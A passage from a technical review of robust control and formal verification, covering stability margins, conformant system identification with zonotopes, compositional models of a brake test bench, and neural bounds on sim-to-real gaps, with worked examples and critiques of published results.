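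The matching stability margin b is a property of a plant and controller together. It is 1 divided by the largest factor by which the loop amplifies disturbances entering at the controller's input and output. An unstable loop has b = 0. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, state Vinnicombe's theorem that every controller whose margin on P₀ exceeds β also stabilises P if and only if δ_ν(P₀, P) ≤ β. Renganathan gives a companion result for the gap metric, that changing the plant lowers b by at most the gap. The same inequality holds for the ν-gap, so engineers can subtract either distance from the old margin to get a lower bound on the new one.

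For 100/(s + 1) with the feedback above, b is about 0.71. The ν-gap to the plant with the lags is about 0.89, which is larger than b, so the theorem does not guarantee stability, and that loop is unstable. The ν-gap to 100/(s − 1) is 0.02, so the theorem guarantees that the loop with that plant is stable.

The cart's margin is 0.182. If the uncontrolled cart's deviation grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, the ν-gap is 0.048, so the new margin must be at least 0.134, and it is in fact 0.135. At 40% per step, the ν-gap equals the original margin of 0.182, and the controller just fails to bring the cart back.

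But the cart leaves the safe zone long before that. If it runs away by more than 26% per step, steady gusts of 0.14 m can push it past 1 m, even though the loop is still stable. At 26%, the one-step error 1 m from the centre is 0.06 m, as the recursion predicts. The theorem covers only stability, not whether the state stays within a hard limit. Renganathan also bounds the change in the loop's response by the gap divided by the product of the old and new margins. That bound applies to energy over a whole run, but a position limit must hold at every moment, and gusts that never stop have infinite energy.

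The theorem also assumes a linear controller. A neural controller is roughly linear near an operating point, and engineers can calculate a margin for its linear approximation there, but that margin is of little use for large movements or for a motor at its limit. For a proof about a neural controller, I'd treat a large ν-gap as a warning and a small one as only passing a first check.

Guerrero and colleagues estimate the ν-gap without knowing the true plant's equations. They send the same input to the plant and the model, find the frequencies that contribute most to the formula, put more of the next input's energy there, and repeat. On a simulated gas turbine, the estimate settled near the correct value of 0.2172 after about 60 rounds. Each round used 9,000 samples taken 0.05 s apart, so 60 rounds on a real turbine would take 7.5 hours. Their method also checks the zero-counting condition.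 In one test the formula gave 0.9308, but the condition was not met, so the program correctly returned 1.

An estimate that is slightly too low could make a controller look safe when it isn't, and Guerrero and colleagues give no error bound for theirs. Their method so far covers only linear plants with one input and one output. Renganathan instead treats the plant's parameters as random and bounds the probability that the gap exceeds a threshold. He warns that the gap metric may be unsuitable for systems with uncertain poles or zeros near the imaginary axis, which includes plants close to the border between stable and unstable.

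### Finding the largest error a proof tolerates

For a neural controller with hard limits on the state, engineers can get the tolerated error from the verification program itself, by enlarging the uncertainty set until the proof fails:

1. Add a disturbance of radius r to every step of the nominal model.
2. Find one value of r for which the proof succeeds and a larger one for which it fails.
3. Run the proof halfway between them, and replace the lower value if it succeeds or the upper value if it fails.
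4. Repeat until the two values are close enough.

For the cart, a good program proves safety at r = 0.14 m but fails at 0.34 m. Halving the interval each time, it fails at 0.24, succeeds at 0.19, fails at 0.215 and closes in on 0.20. Subtracting the 0.14 m already set aside for gusts leaves the same 0.06 m as before. Ten rounds shrink the interval about a thousandfold. A larger disturbance set contains every smaller one, so increasing r can never make an unsafe cart safe. Because the program uses approximations, it may fail at one r and succeed at a larger one, but each successful proof is valid on its own, so the largest successful r is always safe to use.

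This search is practical only if each proof is quick. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) aims to compute reachable sets fast enough for a robot to replan repeatedly while it moves. But its radius describes uncertainty about the starting state, so engineers would need to add an error at every step to use it in this search.

A proof can fail at a given r even if the controller is safe there, because the computed reachable set may be too large. The crude program that ignores how u opposes x gets 0.84 + 0.28 = 1.12 m after one step even with r = 0, so it would report that the cart tolerates no error.

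To tell the two cases apart, engineers can search for a sequence of disturbances within r that makes the model break its specification. If they find one, the limit is real and a better program won't help. If they don't, they can split the starting set into smaller pieces or use tighter approximations and try the proof again. The true tolerance lies between the largest r with a proof and the smallest r with a violation. For the cart, the crude program only places the tolerance between 0 and 0.20 m, while the good one narrows it to a range of millimetres.

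Even a real violation of the enlarged model might never occur on the physical machine, because it may need a push of exactly the wrong size and direction at every step.

How much a proof covers depends heavily on the method. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller together with an energy-like function that bounds how strongly disturbances affect the loop. Whenever they find a state and disturbance that violate the condition this function must meet, they use them for further training. After training, a verification program checks the condition over a whole region. The certified regions were up to 78 times larger than those from a more traditional method that they derived for comparison.

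### Deviations that break trained controllers

When a simulator is too complicated for any of these proofs, engineers can still look for the smallest change to its parameters that causes a failure. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* for controllers trained by trial and error in simulation. They define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of parameter changes under which every run still meets its specification. Computing that set is intractable, so they search for a violation as close as possible to the original parameters.

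The search has two layers. The outer layer proposes a change, such as making a car steer less sharply, and the inner layer looks for the run with the lowest robustness value under that change. An optional step compares this run with the worst run of the unchanged system, because a large difference suggests that the controller is near failure. The table shows the smallest change found to cause a violation in each system, on a normalised scale.

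| System | Single-layer search | Two layers | Two layers with comparison of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| Lunar lander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car driving in a circle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car between two boundaries | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not applicable | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

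The lunar lander is the most worrying case. The single-layer search found no violation in three runs of 10,000 simulations each, which an engineer might have taken as a good sign. With the same budget, the two-layer search found a failure very close to the original parameters. Comparing runs helped in four systems and made the result slightly worse in the other two.

These numbers are upper bounds on tolerance, since an even smaller change might also cause a failure. They also cover only errors that the chosen parameters can represent. Changing the steering gain, for example, affects every step of a run in the same way, so no choice of gain would reproduce the effect of the cart's bad rail joint. The disturbance in a reachability proof is more general because it can change at every step and represent any error of its size.

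Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train a neural controller in simulation on a small region of starting states, check it statistically, then enlarge the region and train again. The final regions were about 6 times larger than mathematically certified ones for a pole on a cart and about 224 times larger for a quadrotor, but the statistical guarantee is weaker. On the physical machines, these controllers did better than the alternatives with and without strong disturbances, and controllers from the last stage of training did better than those from the first.

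Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the region indicates how well a controller will work in reality. This is plausible, because a controller that can recover from many starting states can also recover when an unmodelled push moves the machine into one of them. But two machines are little evidence for a general rule, and engineers can't determine from the size of a region in a simulator how large a one-step error the real machine may have.

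## Fitting uncertainty sets so that the model contains the measurements

The cart's controller tolerates a one-step error of up to 0.06 m on top of the 0.14 m set aside for gusts. To measure the actual error, engineers run the cart in a hall without gusts and compare each new position with the nominal prediction, which is 0.8 times the previous position.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
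| Measured position (m) | 0.500 | 0.421 | 0.303 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Prediction from the previous position (m) | – | 0.400 | 0.337 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
| Residual (m) | – | 0.021 | −0.034 | 0.012 | 0.047 |

Each residual is a recorded one-step error. The smallest symmetric range that contains all four residuals is −0.047 to 0.047 m, and its half-width of 0.047 m is less than the tolerated 0.06 m. Gusts and model error together push the cart by at most 0.187 m per step, so the enlarged model stays within 0.187/0.2 = 0.935 m of the centre and the proof still holds.

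In conformant identification, engineers keep the nominal model and enlarge its uncertainty set until the model can produce what they measured. For the cart, the largest residual determines the set. Most machines are harder to fit because sensors measure only part of the state and different disturbances could have caused the same reading. Lützow and colleagues present ConfID, a method for such machines. Engineers who use it must first decide what the model has to contain.

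### Readings, sequences or states

ConfID can establish any of three conformance relations, each stricter than the one before:

- Reachset conformance: at every time step, the model's reachable set contains every output that the machine can produce at that step.
- Trace conformance: the model can produce every whole sequence of outputs that the machine can.
- Simulation conformance: the model can produce every whole sequence of states and outputs together, with the same disturbances accounting for both.

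The exact relations cover every possible test case. When fitting to data, engineers can only require them for the recorded ones.

The choice between reachset and trace conformance matters even for the cart's single run. Without disturbances, the model goes from 0.5 m to 0.400, 0.320, 0.256 and 0.205 m. The measured positions differ from these by 0.021, −0.017, −0.002 and 0.045 m. If each disturbance is at most a, the reachable set extends a, 1.8a, 2.44a and 2.95a to either side of the undisturbed run, so a = 0.021 m is enough for reachset conformance. Trace conformance needs 0.047 m, because no smaller disturbance takes the model from 0.254 to 0.250 m in the last step. If engineers treat every recorded position as the start of a new test case, each position must lie within a of the prediction from the position before it, so reachset conformance also needs 0.047 m.

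Lützow and colleagues use a pendulum to show that reachset conformance doesn't check whether the model can produce a whole sequence of readings. The pendulum hangs at rest with no torque, and the only uncertainty is an initial disturbance that shifts its angle by either a or −a. It has no speed yet, so the second reading equals the first. The model can therefore produce only (a, a) and (−a, −a), and its reachable set at both steps is {a, −a}. A machine that produces (a, −a) passes the reachset test because each reading is reachable at its own step, even though the model can't produce that sequence.

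A limit that holds for the model, such as "the angle never exceeds a", also holds for this machine. Every run of the model obeys the rule "if the first reading is positive, so is the second", but this rule does not carry over to the machine.

| Relation | Requirements that carry over | What engineers must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset | limits on the outputs at each time | outputs |
| Trace | also rules that link different times, such as "close within 0.5 s of contact" | outputs |
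| Simulation | also rules about states that are not outputs, such as a speed limit when the output is an angle | outputs and the full state |

Reachset conformance is necessary and sufficient for transferring proofs of plain safety limits from the model to the machine (Liu 2024, *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*). It is necessary because the machine could otherwise reach an unsafe output that the model can't, even when the model is safe.

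### Zonotopes and linear programming

ConfID describes uncertainty with zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, …, called generators, and consists of all points

c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …, with every λ between −1 and 1.

In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a square, and adding (1, 1) makes it a hexagon. Zonotopes suit reachability calculations because a linear map of a zonotope is a zonotope, and so is the sum of two zonotopes. The reachable sets of a linear model with zonotopic uncertainty therefore have an explicit formula.

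The method has six steps:

1. Fix the nominal model, from physics or from ordinary model fitting on other data.
2. Choose where uncertainty may enter and in which directions. Each generator gets an unknown scale factor α. The pendulum has five: for the starting angle, the starting speed, the torque, a disturbance of the angle and the sensor noise.
3. Run the nominal model through every test case and linearise it along the way, to find how much one unit of each disturbance changes each later reading.
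4. Require the linearised model to contain every measurement.
5. Find the scale factors that satisfy this requirement with the smallest reachable sets.
6. Add a little more uncertainty to make up for the linearisation.

Step 4 depends on a change of variables. Let d be the difference between a reading and its nominal prediction, and let gᵢ now stand for the effect of one unit of disturbance i on that reading. The model contains the reading if

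d = g₁α₁λ₁ + g₂α₂λ₂ + …

for some λ's between −1 and 1. The α's and λ's are both unknown, so this equation contains products of unknowns and is awkward to solve. Writing βᵢ for αᵢλᵢ turns it into

d = g₁β₁ + g₂β₂ + …, with |βᵢ| ≤ αᵢ.

The problem is now linear. The β's are disturbances that would have produced the measurement, and the α's are the limits they must stay within. For the cart, each β must equal a residual, so we minimise α subject to α ≥ 0.021, 0.034, 0.012 and 0.047.

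The quantity to minimise in step 5 is also linear. It is a sum of the α's, each weighted by how much one unit of that uncertainty widens the reachable output sets. Over the cart's four steps, one metre of sensor error widens each set by 1 m, or 4 m in total. One metre of push per step widens them by 1 + 1.8 + 2.44 + 2.95 = 8.19 m in total. If either could account for a reading, sensor error gives the smaller total. Minimising a linear quantity under linear conditions is called linear programming, and standard software solves very large problems of this kind.

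The same program works for all three relations, which differ only in which β's must agree. For reachset conformance, every reading may have its own history of disturbances. For trace conformance, one history must produce all the readings in a run. For simulation conformance, each step starts from the measured state. A ten-step recording of the pendulum therefore needs 185 β's for reachset conformance but only 32 for trace conformance and 30 for simulation conformance. With 100 recordings of 50 steps each, the weakest relation, reachset conformance, took the longest to establish at 15 s, compared with 1.4 s for trace conformance and 0.45 s for simulation conformance.

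The directions chosen in step 2 can make the problem unsolvable. If the pendulum model includes no direct disturbance of the angle, the new angle follows exactly from the old angle and speed. A single recorded pair of states that breaks this rule then makes simulation conformance impossible, however much torque error and sensor noise the engineers allow.

Reachset or trace conformance established from ten-step recordings guarantees nothing about an eleventh step. Simulation conformance works one step at a time, so a longer run stays inside the model as long as each of its steps does.

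### Making up for the linearisation

The linearised model may contain a measurement that the original nonlinear model can't produce. For example, a quadrotor rotor's thrust is proportional to the square of its command. In units where hovering takes a command of 1 and gives a thrust of 1, a command error of up to 0.1 in either direction gives thrusts from 0.81 to 1.21. The linearised formula, 1 + 2 × error, gives 0.80 to 1.20, so it contains a measured thrust of 0.805 that the nonlinear model can't produce.

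The linearisation error is the square of the command error, so it lies between 0 and 0.01. ConfID adds the negative of this range to the model as extra uncertainty. This uncertainty can offset the linearisation error, so the nonlinear model can produce anything that the linearised model can. The nonlinear model's range of thrusts becomes 0.80 to 1.21, which includes 0.805 and is 2.5% wider than before.

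Lützow and colleagues tested this compensation on a simulated quadrotor, scaling its disturbances from a quarter of their normal size to four times it. The compensation made the reachable sets 7% larger with the smallest disturbances and 30% larger with the largest. With it, simulation-conformant models reproduced every recording used for fitting and about 96% of new ones. Without it, coverage fell from about 90% to 70% as the disturbances grew. Omitting it affected reachset and trace conformance much less, with about 93% of new recordings still covered, because the uncertainties of a whole run can usually account for the error.

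The earlier method in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) can check containment against a computed reachable set that is larger than the true one. If engineers later verify the model with a more precise program, its smaller sets may leave out behaviour that they measured. Lützow and Althoff therefore require the verification program to be the same as the one used for fitting, or more conservative. ConfID removes this dependence because the nonlinear model itself can produce the recorded data. But an ordinary verification program adds its own allowance for linearisation to the one already in the model, so the sets in the final proof are larger than they need to be.

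### Results for a pendulum, a quadrotor and an industrial robot

Lützow and colleagues deliberately made the two simulated machines differ from their nominal models. The pendulum was 5% longer than modelled, and the quadrotor had 5% more mass and moment of inertia. They fitted each model to 200 recordings of ten steps each, tested it on 100 new ones, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the average percentage of new recordings that satisfied each relation, and the size of the quadrotor's reachable sets relative to those of the reachset-conformant model.

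| Model fitted for | Pendulum: reachset | Pendulum: trace | Pendulum: simulation | Quadrotor: trace | Quadrotor: simulation | Quadrotor: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trace | 99 | 98 | 5 | 97 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Simulation | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 1.67 |

The reachset-conformant models contained nearly every reading but could not reproduce any of the new sequences (the zeros in the top row). Sensor noise is a likely reason. A reachset fit can account for each reading with a different swing, but reproducing a sequence requires one swing that matches all its readings, and a smooth swing does not jump up and down with the noise. A trace-conformant model therefore has to allow a new sensor error at every step.

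For the quadrotor, this stricter model has sets only 1% larger, and its linear program is quicker to solve. Trace conformance therefore looks like the better default when engineers can measure only outputs. Simulation conformance makes the sets 67% larger and requires measurements of the full state, so it seems worth using only for requirements about states that are not outputs, such as a speed limit when the output is a position.

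They also tried a simpler method, which takes the largest prediction errors, draws a box around them and rescales the box on held-out recordings. For trace conformance, its sets were 30% larger than ConfID's for the quadrotor and 10% larger for a real robot. Its coverage on the quadrotor fell below 90% in up to 16 of the 50 repeats, whereas the coverage of ConfID's reachset-conformant models never did.

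The real robot was a KUKA KR300 R2500, an industrial arm with six joints, and the data came from a public benchmark. The robot's model has 12 state variables. Each test case was a window of five 0.1 s steps. The reachset- and trace-conformant models had sets of the same size and covered about 98% of new windows. No fit with 200 windows took more than a few seconds.

Two features of this test limit what we can conclude from it about the arm. The sets were fitted to low-pass filtered recordings, so a brief jerk that the filter removed could fall outside them. The new windows also came from the same pool of 34 recorded motions as the windows used for fitting, so high coverage on them is good evidence that the sets will cover more of the same motions but weak evidence that they will cover a new one.

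The robot also exposed a weakness in the compensation. Friction reverses direction when a joint does, and the model represents this with a steep curve, tanh(20v), where v is the joint's speed. The linearisation error depends on the curve's second derivative, which reaches about 308 close to zero speed but is only about 1 at 0.2 rad/s. Near a reversal, a small uncertainty in speed therefore produces a large allowance for linearisation error. This allowance makes the speed more uncertain at the next step, which requires a still larger allowance.

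For the simulation-conformant models, this recursion diverged over several steps, so Lützow and colleagues could report coverage over whole windows only for the linearised version. It also diverged for the reachset- and trace-conformant models in one of the 50 repeats, which they left out of the averages. They had already removed torque uncertainty from those models because it would have caused the same divergence. This is a serious obstacle because nearly every robot joint has friction and reverses direction. However, the divergence comes from the crude bound on the linearisation error, and a tighter bound might prevent it.

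### A robot arm that went unstable

An earlier project used this approach to produce a working controller on hardware. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) used a Schunk LWA-4P, a six-joint arm whose controller reads the positions and sends motor currents every 4 ms. They recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of motion and treated every sample as the start of a new test case, which gave them 497,880 test cases for each joint.

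Their controller first cancels the known effects of mass, gravity and rotation, so that each joint's acceleration should equal the command. The uncertainty set covers whatever the cancellation misses. They fitted this set for six versions of the model, some of which included the communication delay or the observer, the software that estimates speed from position. For the joint nearest the base, the acceleration uncertainty had to be 2.20 rad/s² with the simplest model, but only 0.76 rad/s² with the most detailed one, which included both the delay and the observer.

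All six models contained all the data. Liu and colleagues then let an optimiser choose the controller's gains together with the uncertainty set. It looked for the smallest reachable tracking error, subject to the limits of the motors and to the model still containing the recordings. For the joint nearest the base, the results were:

| | Model without delay or observer | Model with both |
|---|---|---|
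| Natural frequency chosen for the controller | 100 | 19.3 |
| Predicted size of the error set | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Behaviour of the real arm | unstable | within the model |

The simpler model predicted less than half the error, but the gains chosen with it made the real arm unstable. Under such an aggressive controller, a delay of a few milliseconds causes overcorrection, much as the small lags did in the linear plant with a gain of 100. The initial recordings used a hand-tuned controller with a natural frequency of 20, and in them the delay missing from the model looked like an ordinary small disturbance.

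Liu and colleagues point out that reachset conformance does not transfer stability from the model to the machine, and that their recordings had not excited the behaviour that mattered. To address this, they fit the model and choose the gains, run the arm with those gains, and check whether the model contains the new data. If it doesn't, they add the new data to the old and repeat the process. The process converged only for the two models that included the delay, and the one that also included the observer passed on the first attempt for all six joints.

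This seems to be the right way to use conformant identification with a new controller, neural or otherwise, because changing the controller changes the states the machine reaches and the commands it receives. But the check happens on the physical machine after the new controller has started running, and an unstable arm can damage itself or injure someone. The first runs therefore need low speeds, an empty workspace or a backup controller.

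### Connecting models of separate components

Different teams build and test the parts of a large machine. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every part has a reachset-conformant model, connecting these models gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole machine. The parts may be connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For a machine with three parts and five possible suppliers for each, engineers would need 15 component models instead of 125 models of complete machines.

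With parts in series, the first model's reachable set contains the first part's real output. Engineers use this whole set as the input to the second model, so the second model's reachable set includes every output it allows for the real signal. One of those outputs is the second part's real output. With parts in parallel, every part receives the same input, and the argument applies to each separately.

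The theorem requires strictly causal feedback, where the input at each step depends only on outputs from earlier steps. This avoids circular reasoning even though each part's input depends on the other's output. If the sets contain all the real outputs up to step k − 1, they contain the real input at step k, and so the real output at step k. By induction, they contain the real outputs at every step.

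Unlike the theorem of Abbas and Fainekos about closeness under feedback, this one needs no small-gain condition, because containment puts no limit on the size of the sets. If we connect separate models of the cart and its controller in this way, starting from a known position, the calculation overestimates just as the crude program did, because the set of possible commands leaves out which command belongs to which position. The half-width of the position set grows from 0.14 m after one step to 0.36, 0.72 and 1.30 m over the next three. A model of the whole closed loop gives only 0.41 m after four steps. Both models contain the real cart, but only the second gives a set small enough to be useful in a proof.

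As I read the proof, the theorem does not cover the shortcut of joining the models' equations and computing the reachable set of the result, which would avoid this growth. The pendulum shows how the shortcut can fail. If its readings go to a speed estimator that subtracts each reading from the next, the machine that produces (a, −a) gives an estimate of −2a. The model's sequences are (a, a) and (−a, −a), so the joined equations always give zero. The joined model misses the real output even though each part has a reachset-conformant model. The proof lets readings at different steps combine freely, which includes (a, −a) but also produces the wide sets.

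Trace-conformant parts don't have this problem. Each model can produce the exact signals that pass between the real parts, so engineers can join the equations and keep the narrower sets. This is another reason to prefer trace conformance, given its small drawbacks in the quadrotor experiment.

### The brake bench

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tried their method on a car brake on a test bench. A hydraulic unit turns a requested pressure into pressure at the caliper, which presses the pads against the disc to produce a braking torque. The torque depends on friction, which varies with temperature, water and corrosion.

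They recorded eight braking runs from an equivalent speed of 100 km/h, each lasting 1.5 s. Before each run, 20 gentler brakings brought the disc to a chosen condition. Some runs followed hot brakings, one took place under a water spray, and one used a disc that had rusted for several days.

No single set of parameters fitted all these conditions. When they fitted one ordinary model to six of the runs, its mean squared pressure error was 0.175, compared with at most 0.023 for models fitted to each run separately. They then fitted an uncertainty set around the shared model, and the resulting reachable sets also contained the two remaining runs. That was an easy test, because both runs were dry and at moderate temperatures, while the six used for fitting included the wet and rusty ones.

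A software change soon broke the containment. After they doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster, and a new run left the model's sets between 0.2 and 0.4 s. They repaired the model without going back to the old data, by requiring the new uncertainty set to contain the old one scaled by a factor λ. Setting λ = 1 keeps the old set in full, which suits cases where the machine is unchanged and more data has arrived, while λ = 0 starts the fit afresh. They chose λ = 0.99, and the bound on one of the pressure disturbances rose from 1.30 to 1.71. The repaired model contains the new run by construction, but one run is very little evidence about the modified brake.

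To test composition, they treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a small neural network to predict its pressure. They added uncertainty to the network and fitted a separate model of the friction. The joined model predicts torque directly from the requested pressure. Its sets contained all eight runs but were wider than those of the physics-based model. Joining the equations was safe here because the torque at each step in the friction model depends only on the pressure at the same step.

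The statistical guarantee is much weaker than these plots suggest. If engineers fit d scale factors to n test cases, a new test case falls within the model with an average probability of at least 1 − d/(n + 1), provided that it is exchangeable with the old ones. When models are connected, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, whether or not the failures are related. The physics-based model had six scale factors fitted to six runs, which guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. The pressure network had 18 scale factors and the friction model had three, all fitted to eight runs, so the limit on their combined chance of failure is 21/9, which is greater than 1 and therefore guarantees nothing. Raising the guarantee for these two connected models to 95% would take 419 runs, with 8,380 gentler brakings to prepare them.

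Another problem is that the network was trained on the same eight runs that were later used to fit its uncertainty. A network usually predicts its training data better than new data, so the fitted uncertainty is probably too small. Using separate runs for training and fitting would avoid this. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues present the eight runs as a demonstration of the workflow and say that useful guarantees would need many more.

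### Whether the bench resembles the assembled machine

For connected models, however many runs are made, the guarantee requires each part's test cases on the bench to be exchangeable with those it will encounter inside the assembled machine. This means that if the bench recordings were shuffled together with one from the finished car, no one could tell from their joint distribution which one came from the car.

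The brake data fail this test for ordinary driving. All eight runs used the same pressure request, a constant 54 bar. A driver presses the pedal by varying amounts, and an anti-lock system releases and reapplies the pressure several times a second. If the hydraulic unit lags behind fast changes, these recordings can show the lag only at the start of each run. Four hundred more runs at 54 bar would bring the formula's result close to 95%, but that result would apply only to braking at 54 bar.

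Feedback makes the premise harder to meet. The anti-lock system sets the pressure according to the wheel's behaviour, which depends on the friction, which depends on the pressure. The hydraulic unit's inputs in the finished car therefore depend partly on the other parts, so its supplier can't know their distribution in advance.

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues suggest running the component tests so that the input recorded for each part equals the output recorded for the part before it. The recordings then fit together into test cases for the whole system. This is sound, but the teams lose some of the promised independence, because each needs realistic signals from its neighbours before it can run its own tests. The bench study doesn't show whether teams can manage this, because its pressure and torque data came from the same runs of an already assembled brake, so the signals matched automatically.

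Once engineers have a prototype, they can check the premise by recording the signals between its parts and comparing them with the bench inputs, for instance in how fast the requested pressure changes. If they find a difference, the bench guarantee does not apply, and they should refit the component's uncertainty with recordings from the prototype. Otherwise, the premise is plausible but unproven, since the signals may differ in a way they didn't check.

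## Bounding the error at every state and input

The uncertainty sets fitted to the robot arms and the brake stay the same size whatever the machine is doing, so they have to cover the largest error anywhere, even if it occurs where it does no harm.

Suppose a worn stretch of rail within 0.2 m of the track's centre can throw the cart an extra 0.5 m in one step, while the one-step error everywhere else is at most 0.05 m. If the same error bound applies at every position, the cart can tolerate at most 0.06 m, so the proof fails for a model with a disturbance of 0.5 m everywhere. But a step from the worn stretch ends at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.14 + 0.5 = 0.80 m from the centre, and a step from anywhere else in the safe zone ends at most 0.8 + 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.99 m away. A bound that varies with position can therefore prove that the cart stays in the safe zone.

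A simulation-gap function γ is a bound of this kind. If f is the nominal model and f̂ the target system, then

|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every state x, every command u and each state variable i. A verification program can then treat the target system as the nominal model plus a disturbance between −γ and γ. In the studies that developed the idea, the target system is a detailed simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet. Such a simulator is a black box to a verification program, whereas a short equation with a bounded disturbance is not.

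*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) builds γ from terms chosen in advance, such as the square of a pendulum's angle. A poor choice of terms makes the bound too loose, so *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network, which can take almost any shape.

### From samples to the points between them

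Their method has four steps:

1. Choose sample states so that every state is within a distance rₓ of one of them, and sample commands so that every command is within rᵤ of one.
2. Run the model and the simulator for one step from every pair of sample state and command, and record the error between them.
3. Train a network G that is at least as large as the recorded error at every sample but never above a ceiling η there. Lower η as far as training allows.
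4. Add a correction so that the bound also holds between samples.

The correction relies on Lipschitz constants. Let E be the true error in one state variable. Suppose E changes by at most Lₓ per unit of state and Lᵤ per unit of command, and G by at most L_G per unit of distance in state and command together. Take any point (x, u), with s as the nearest sample. Then:

- E(x, u) ≤ E(s) + Lₓrₓ + Lᵤrᵤ, because the error can't change faster than its Lipschitz constants allow;
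- E(s) ≤ G(s), because training put the network above every recorded error;
- G(s) ≤ G(x, u) + L_G√(rₓ² + rᵤ²), because the network can't change faster than L_G allows.

Putting these together gives

E(x, u) ≤ G(x, u) + Lₓrₓ + Lᵤrᵤ + L_G√(rₓ² + rᵤ²).

Everything after G(x, u) is the correction. It is the same at every point, and it shrinks as the samples get closer together.

### A correction larger than the error

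Sangeerth and Jagtap apply this to a Mecanum robot, whose wheels carry rollers that let it drive sideways as well as forwards. It moves in a 3 m by 3 m area at up to 1 m/s in each direction. The model adds 0.3 s of travel at the commanded speed to the old position. The sampling distances are rₓ = 0.01 and rᵤ = 0.014, the error's Lipschitz constants are about 1.03, and L_G is 10. These values give the following bounds along the two axes, in metres per step.

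| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling η on the fitted network | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Correction for changes in the robot's error | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Correction for changes in the network | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Bound where the network reaches its ceiling | 0.307 | 0.277 |

The correction totals 0.197 m, about twice the fitted error. Most of it comes from L_G, a limit that Sangeerth and Jagtap chose for their own network, rather than from the robot. On the first axis, the bound can exceed the 0.3 m that the robot covers in a step at full speed.

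The neural bound varies with the state and command, but on the first axis a constant bound would be tighter everywhere. Every recorded error on that axis is at most 0.11 m, so the error anywhere is at most 0.11 + 0.025 = 0.135 m, while the neural bound is never below 0.197 m.

The chosen constant causes this problem, which is easy to fix. With L_G = 0.1, the network's share of the correction would fall to 0.002 m, and G could still rise from zero to 0.1 m across a metre of floor. Another option is to replace the network with the recorded error at the nearest sample plus 0.025 m, which needs a large table but no training.

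The 2024 study has a similar problem with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot whose model takes forward speed and turning rate as inputs. The robot can move at most 0.01 m in each 0.01 s step, but the bound on its position error is about 0.063 m. A disturbance of that size could cancel every movement, so no controller can guarantee that the enlarged model ever reaches a target.

Even so, Sangeerth and colleagues report that a program used this bound to compute a controller that steered the simulated TurtleBot past obstacles to its target. A controller computed without the bound hit an obstacle. They leave out the details of the computation, so it is unclear how the program found a controller that the published numbers rule out. The successful run shows that allowing for some error helped, but the published bound can't guarantee success.

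### The cost of covering every state and input

A smaller sampling distance tightens the bound. For the pendulum in the 2024 study, reducing the distance from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the bound on the gap in angular speed from 0.203 to 0.056 rad/s. Much of the original bound therefore came from the spacing of the samples rather than from a mismatch between model and simulator.

Halving the sampling distance takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, where d is the number of state and command variables. In the table, every variable runs from 0 to 1, and the samples form a square grid with no point more than 0.05 from the nearest sample.

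| Variables (states and commands) | Approximate number of samples |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 216 million |
| 8 | 410 billion |
| 18 (a six-joint arm with 12 state variables) | 2 × 10²⁹ |

The Mecanum robot has only two state variables and two commands. At the stated distances, a square grid has about 45,000 positions and 10,200 commands, or about 460 million test cases. Each lasts 0.3 s, so a real robot would need to drive for more than four years, not counting the time to place it at each starting point. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* therefore describes methods of this type as suited mainly to simulators.

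Known symmetries can reduce the number of samples needed. A flat floor is the same everywhere, so the Mecanum robot's error shouldn't depend on its position, and testing the 10,200 commands from a single spot would be enough. But the engineers then have to justify the symmetry, and a ramp or a change of carpet would break it.

The covering argument can also be limited to the region that the machine will use. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) apply the same argument to a neural plant model, but they trust the model only within a certain distance of its training data. They drop points where the model predicts badly from the trusted region, which lowers the error bound in the rest. Their planner aims only for states that are further from the region's edge than the error bound, so the real machine can't leave the region even if the model's error is as large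 as the bound allows. They applied this to a quadrotor with six state variables and to a seven-joint arm, whose state spaces are both too large to cover with a full grid. The method requires at least as many independent commands as state variables, which is true of an arm whose joint speeds are commanded directly but not of most machines with momentum.

### When the same command gives different results

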